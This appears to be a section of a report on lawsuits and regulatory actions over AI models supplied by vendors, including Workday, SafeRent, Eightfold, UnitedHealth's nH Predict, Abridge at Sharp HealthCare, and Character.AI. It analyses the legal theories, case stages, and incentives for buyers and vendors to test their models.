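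Authorities also choose their cases, usually after something has gone wrong, so these four can't show how often partners neglect safety work. One involved a death, and another involved a technology company already famous for its AI. Rite Aid had been under an FTC order since 2010 that required it to oversee how vendors protected personal data, which made it easier to act against than a retailer with a clean record. There would have been nothing to investigate if Uber had changed its radar frequency a year earlier, or if a hospital had asked Pieces for its method and then declined to buy.

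An audit can avoid part of this bias because it doesn't need a victim. The Ontario audit of AI scribes, for example, covered both the purchasing agency and the vendors' products, but the auditor still chose which programme to examine. To estimate how often buyers and vendors leave a test undone, an authority would have to inspect a random sample of purchases.

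## Lawsuits over models supplied by vendors

People who think a vendor's model has harmed them can sue without waiting for a regulator to take up their case. Job applicants, tenants, patients and a bereaved mother have sued companies at different points in the supply chain. So far the courts have mostly decided which claims may continue, not whether the companies are liable.

A defendant usually starts with a motion to dismiss, which Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* calls a legal "So what?" The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. A plaintiff who gets past this stage has shown that the legal theory is plausible, but not that the model discriminated against or injured anyone. One federal trial judge's reading of the law also doesn't bind other judges.

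Certification determines who can sue together. A class action generally covers everyone who fits its definition, unless they opt out. A collective action, the form used for federal age-discrimination claims, covers only people who choose to join. Preliminary certification of a collective lets the plaintiffs notify people who could join. If the defendant later asks to break up the group, the judge looks at the evidence more closely, but still to decide whether the members' claims are similar enough to hear together.

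A settlement ends a case without a finding of fault. Companies settle weak claims to save legal costs and strong ones to avoid a verdict, so a payment is poor evidence that a company was at fault. The settlement terms can still affect how the company operates for years.

### Workday as the employers' agent

In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers that used its hiring platform. He says he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform since 2017 and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday is a large software company, not a startup, but like the vendors in this report, it supplies AI that other firms use to make decisions about people.

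Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. But she let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had let Workday's software do part of their traditional hiring work by rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Lin saw no legal difference between giving that work to software and giving it to a person.

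Under her theory, a software vendor is an employer's agent only if its product participates in the employer's decision. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet took no part in choosing whom to reject.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, which employers then use without knowing this. The employers would lack the intent needed for a claim of intentional discrimination. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, apparently nobody would be liable. Lin wrote that agency liability exists to close this accountability gap.

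Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he hadn't alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. A vendor therefore can't defend itself against such a claim by saying that it never looked for a disparity. Lin also dismissed a claim under California law that Workday had aided discrimination by employers, though she let Mobley amend it. That claim required Workday to have known about the discrimination. A knowledge requirement can discourage testing, because a vendor that never tests is safer than one that tests, finds a problem and keeps selling.

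### The age claim and the missing ages

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI had not recommended. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, but Judge Lin pointed to the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She left the two sides to work out which of these labels mean that an applicant was not recommended. She also reasoned that the software may play a part in the decision even if it can't reject anyone until an employer acts.

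Workday argued in January 2026 that the age-discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and that two federal appeals courts have ruled that way, according to HR Dive. Lin took the opposite view in 2024 and the age claim has continued, but an appeal could end it without any court examining the software.

On 22 June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed on behalf of people who live and applied for jobs outside California, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she did so because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates the tools from California. She also kept a claim that the software uses gaps in work history as a stand-in for disability, but dismissed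 a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday also asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most people in the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and that the expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday contains no ages.

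The missing ages illustrate how the information needed for a test is split between Workday and the employers. Workday hosts the applicants' data and can look up the scores with a customer's consent, but its contracts bar it from looking at confidential personal data without a court order. The employers can roughly estimate age from graduation years and work histories, but each sees only its own applicants.

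Suppose an employer has 200 applicants over 40 and 200 younger ones, and the software recommends 20% of the first group and 25% of the second. The gap could easily be due to chance in groups of that size. If 100 employers had the same result, the pooled figures would cover 40,000 applicants, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The employers could authorise Workday or an outside auditor to do this calculation, and a contract could require it. Otherwise, each employer may see nothing unusual in its own results, and the vendor has no permission to combine them.

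Workday said in a statement reported by Claims Journal that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Those tests may have used data other than the customer's. Epic's first sepsis model shows why a customer might still want the tests repeated on its own cases.

### Scores for tenants and job applicants

*Louis v. SafeRent* relied on a more direct theory, that the vendor itself broke the law, whoever it was working for. SafeRent scores rental applicants for landlords. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was denied an apartment in 2021 after getting a low score. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have paid much of the rent. According to the complaint, the score counted credit history but ignored the voucher, which put Black and Hispanic voucher holders at a disadvantage.

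The property manager told Louis that it couldn't override the screening result. SafeRent argued in court that landlords make the decisions. Each company could therefore say the other had turned her down. SafeRent could have checked its scores against how reliably voucher holders paid rent, but it would have needed rent records from landlords. Each landlord had those records for its own tenants but couldn't see how the score worked.

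In July 2023 a federal judge let the main housing-discrimination claims against SafeRent continue. The Fair Housing Act bans practices that make housing unavailable for discriminatory reasons, and its wording doesn't limit that ban to landlords. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation had validated the score. The payment is small for a national screening company, but the validation term requires a safety test whose result SafeRent can't judge alone.

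The suit against Eightfold, a startup that rates job applicants, concerns consumer reporting rather than bias. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued in a California state court in January 2026, and the case is now in federal court. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) summarises their allegations that Eightfold compiles data about applicants, predicts whether they would suit the job and may label them a "team player" or an "introvert", all before a person reads the application. The plaintiffs argue that this makes its ratings consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that lets people see and correct their credit files.

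If the plaintiffs are right, the vendor would have to let applicants dispute the information it holds on them and follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate. The law would then require it to check its information, but not necessarily to look for differences between groups. National Law Review points out that the plaintiffs needn't prove that the algorithm was biased, and that the law provides $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. For a class of a million applicants, the minimum would be $100 million.

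Eightfold says that its information comes from applicants and from its customers under contract, and that candidates can view and correct errors (HR Brew, 2026). The plaintiffs say they had no chance to do so, according to Fortune (2026), which names Microsoft and PayPal among the companies that use the platform. A court could settle that disagreement with evidence, but the legal question of whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency is harder. In its motion to dismiss, Eightfold argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

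Whether Eightfold resembles a credit bureau depends largely on what its software does with the data. It looks more like one if the software combines the résumés an employer received with information from elsewhere and Eightfold sells the employer a judgment about each person, but it looks like the maker of a filing system if the software only sorts those résumés. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the case as a test of this question on 1 October.

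TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should decide how far a developer's responsibility extends, not courts applying a law written decades ago. That objection is reasonable where the old wording doesn't fit, but it is weaker in Mobley's case, because Lin relied on the word "agent", which Congress itself had put in the statutes.

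### What the 90% error rate measures

In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict. This software estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. UnitedHealth bought its maker, naviHealth, in 2020. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used the estimates to override patients' doctors and end payment too early, and that it knew the model had a 90% error rate.

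The 90% is the alleged share of appealed refusals that UnitedHealth or a federal administrative judge later reversed, not the share of the model's predictions that were wrong. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 100%.

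Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would raise the reversal rate. Insurers can also reverse a refusal because a missing document arrived late. And patients don't appeal when the model predicts too long a stay, so the rate leaves out those errors. The health-policy group KFF found that across Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare, insurers overturned about 82% of the prior authorisation refusals that patients or doctors appealed in 2023. A rate of 90% would therefore be high, but not far enough above the usual rate to show that a model is faulty.

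UnitedHealth was unusually well placed to test nH Predict because it owned the developer, held the predictions and knew which refusals it had reversed. It could have asked independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody appealed. In response to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth said that the tool only guides caregivers about what a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The developer and the insurer belong to the same group of companies, so the gap in responsibility is between the software and the staff who use it.

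In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith under the contract went forward to discovery. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that software made them instead. Humana, an insurer that used nH Predict as an outside customer, faces a similar lawsuit filed in December 2023.

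The contract theory lets patients who could never sue over a model's design hold the incumbent to its own promise. But it gives UnitedHealth little reason to test the model. The company would still break its promise if it replaced doctors with an accurate model, and it might keep the promise while using a bad model if doctors properly reviewed the output. An insurer could also avoid future claims of this kind by stating in its plan documents that it uses AI.

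### A hospital sued over a startup's recordings

Abridge is a startup that sells an AI scribe. Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, began using it in 2025. That November, a patient, Jose Saucedo, filed a proposed class action against Sharp but not Abridge. He alleges that Sharp recorded his appointment without his permission, and that his medical notes contained a false statement that he had been told about the recording and had consented.

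California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and its privacy law allows damages of $5,000 per violation. By the complaint's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At one violation per patient, damages would exceed $500 million. If Sharp's contract capped Abridge's liability at a year's fees, as many AI contracts do, Sharp would recover very little of that from Abridge.

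Sharp needed to test how staff used the product more than whether its medical content was accurate. It needed to know whether clinicians asked for consent before recording and whether the notes described what had happened. Sharp could have checked a sample of notes against the recordings, which were on Abridge's systems, according to the complaint. If the product added a statement about consent by default, Abridge could have found the problem before any hospital did. Abridge could reasonably argue that only the clinician in the room can ask for consent, and Sharp could respond that no product should document consent that nobody gave. The allegations don't establish which of them would be right.

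Other patients might sue the vendor as well. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), Lin let people who had called companies' customer-service lines sue Google, whose AI had processed the calls. At that stage, she considered it enough that Google could use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. By that reasoning, a contract that lets a vendor use data for its own purposes can make the vendor liable to people who never signed it. Most of the AI contracts Mack analysed give the vendor that right.

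### Google and Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* involved a company that supplied the AI startup itself. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by the startup Character Technologies. She sued the startup, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the startup with computing services. The founders had earlier worked on chatbots at Google, and in 2024 Google rehired them and paid to license the startup's technology.

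In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She also accepted that Google could be liable under the component-parts doctrine, because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in building its models into the app.

Google said it was entirely separate from the startup and hadn't designed or managed any part of the app. The startup had the records of conversations and could have tested how its characters responded to a child in distress. Garcia alleged that Google had its own evidence, because its staff had warned about the risks of an earlier chatbot the founders had worked on. If both claims were true, Google had received the warnings but didn't run the app, and the founders of the startup that ran it knew about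 them.

The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and they did not publish the terms, so the court will not determine how much Google contributed. The ruling is also a poor guide to a laboratory's usual liability, because Google allegedly shared people, technology and infrastructure with the startup. The laboratory in the stroke example sells the same access to thousands of customers and may never have heard of the product. A court could easily find that such a laboratory took no part in integrating its model.

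### More defendants, and the same duties for incumbents

| Case | Supplier sued | Its customer sued | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobley | Workday | No employer | Preliminary collective; hearing in March 2027 |
| Louis | SafeRent | Property manager | Settlement in 2024 |
| Kistler | Eightfold | No employer | Motion to dismiss |
| UnitedHealth | naviHealth, a subsidiary | UnitedHealth | Two contract claims survived in 2025 |
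| Saucedo | Not Abridge | Sharp | Complaint |
| Garcia | Google | Character Technologies | Settlement in 2026 |

Under the rulings so far, vendors can be liable as well as the established firms that use their models. Lin wrote in her 2024 order that employers can't escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to someone else. If Eightfold's ratings were consumer reports, employers too would have to follow the credit-reporting law, which requires them to get an applicant's permission for a report and to provide a copy before rejecting anyone because of it.

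Mobley would have needed more than 100 lawsuits to pursue every employer that turned him down, each with a single rejection as evidence. Suing Workday let him treat those rejections as a pattern. An employer that expects applicants to sue the vendor may feel less need to test the software, even though its legal duty hasn't changed.

The vendors mainly reply that they don't control how customers use their products. Workday told the court in November that each customer decides whether to turn on the three disputed features and how to configure them, and that recruiters make the final choice. Two different companies built the features and trained them on different data. Workday therefore argues that its role can be judged only job by job.

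This reply has some merit, since an employer may ignore the scores or write a job description that excludes older people before the software processes any résumés. But it doesn't cover the part of the product that the vendor controls. If Candidate Skills Match gave lower ratings to equally skilled people because they had graduated in 1985, the employer's settings would not be the cause, and a recruiter looking at one label would probably not notice.

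Workday also notes that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because employers reject most applicants with or without AI, and people who join a lawsuit about rejection have usually been rejected many times. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employers before and after the employers turned a feature on.

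California's AB 316 still lets a vendor argue that its customer is to blame. Federal policy is also moving in the vendors' favour. Mills reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing disparate-impact rules conflicts with Title VII, the main employment-discrimination statute. The memo can't stop private lawsuits, but it makes them more important because government agencies are less likely to bring such cases.

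These cases also don't involve the smallest vendors. Workday, Google and UnitedHealth can pay large judgments, and Eightfold has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. A lawyer has little reason to bring a class action against a company with €3 million, so patients harmed by the stroke vendor's model would mostly sue the device company or the hospital. The new theories of vendor liability therefore offer little protection to incumbents that buy from vendors this small.

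The legal risk to larger vendors now depends heavily on whether applicants can rely on pooled evidence. If Lin decides in March that each applicant must prove the case separately for each employer, Workday could still in principle be liable as an agent, but few applicants could afford to show that its software had kept them from getting a job.
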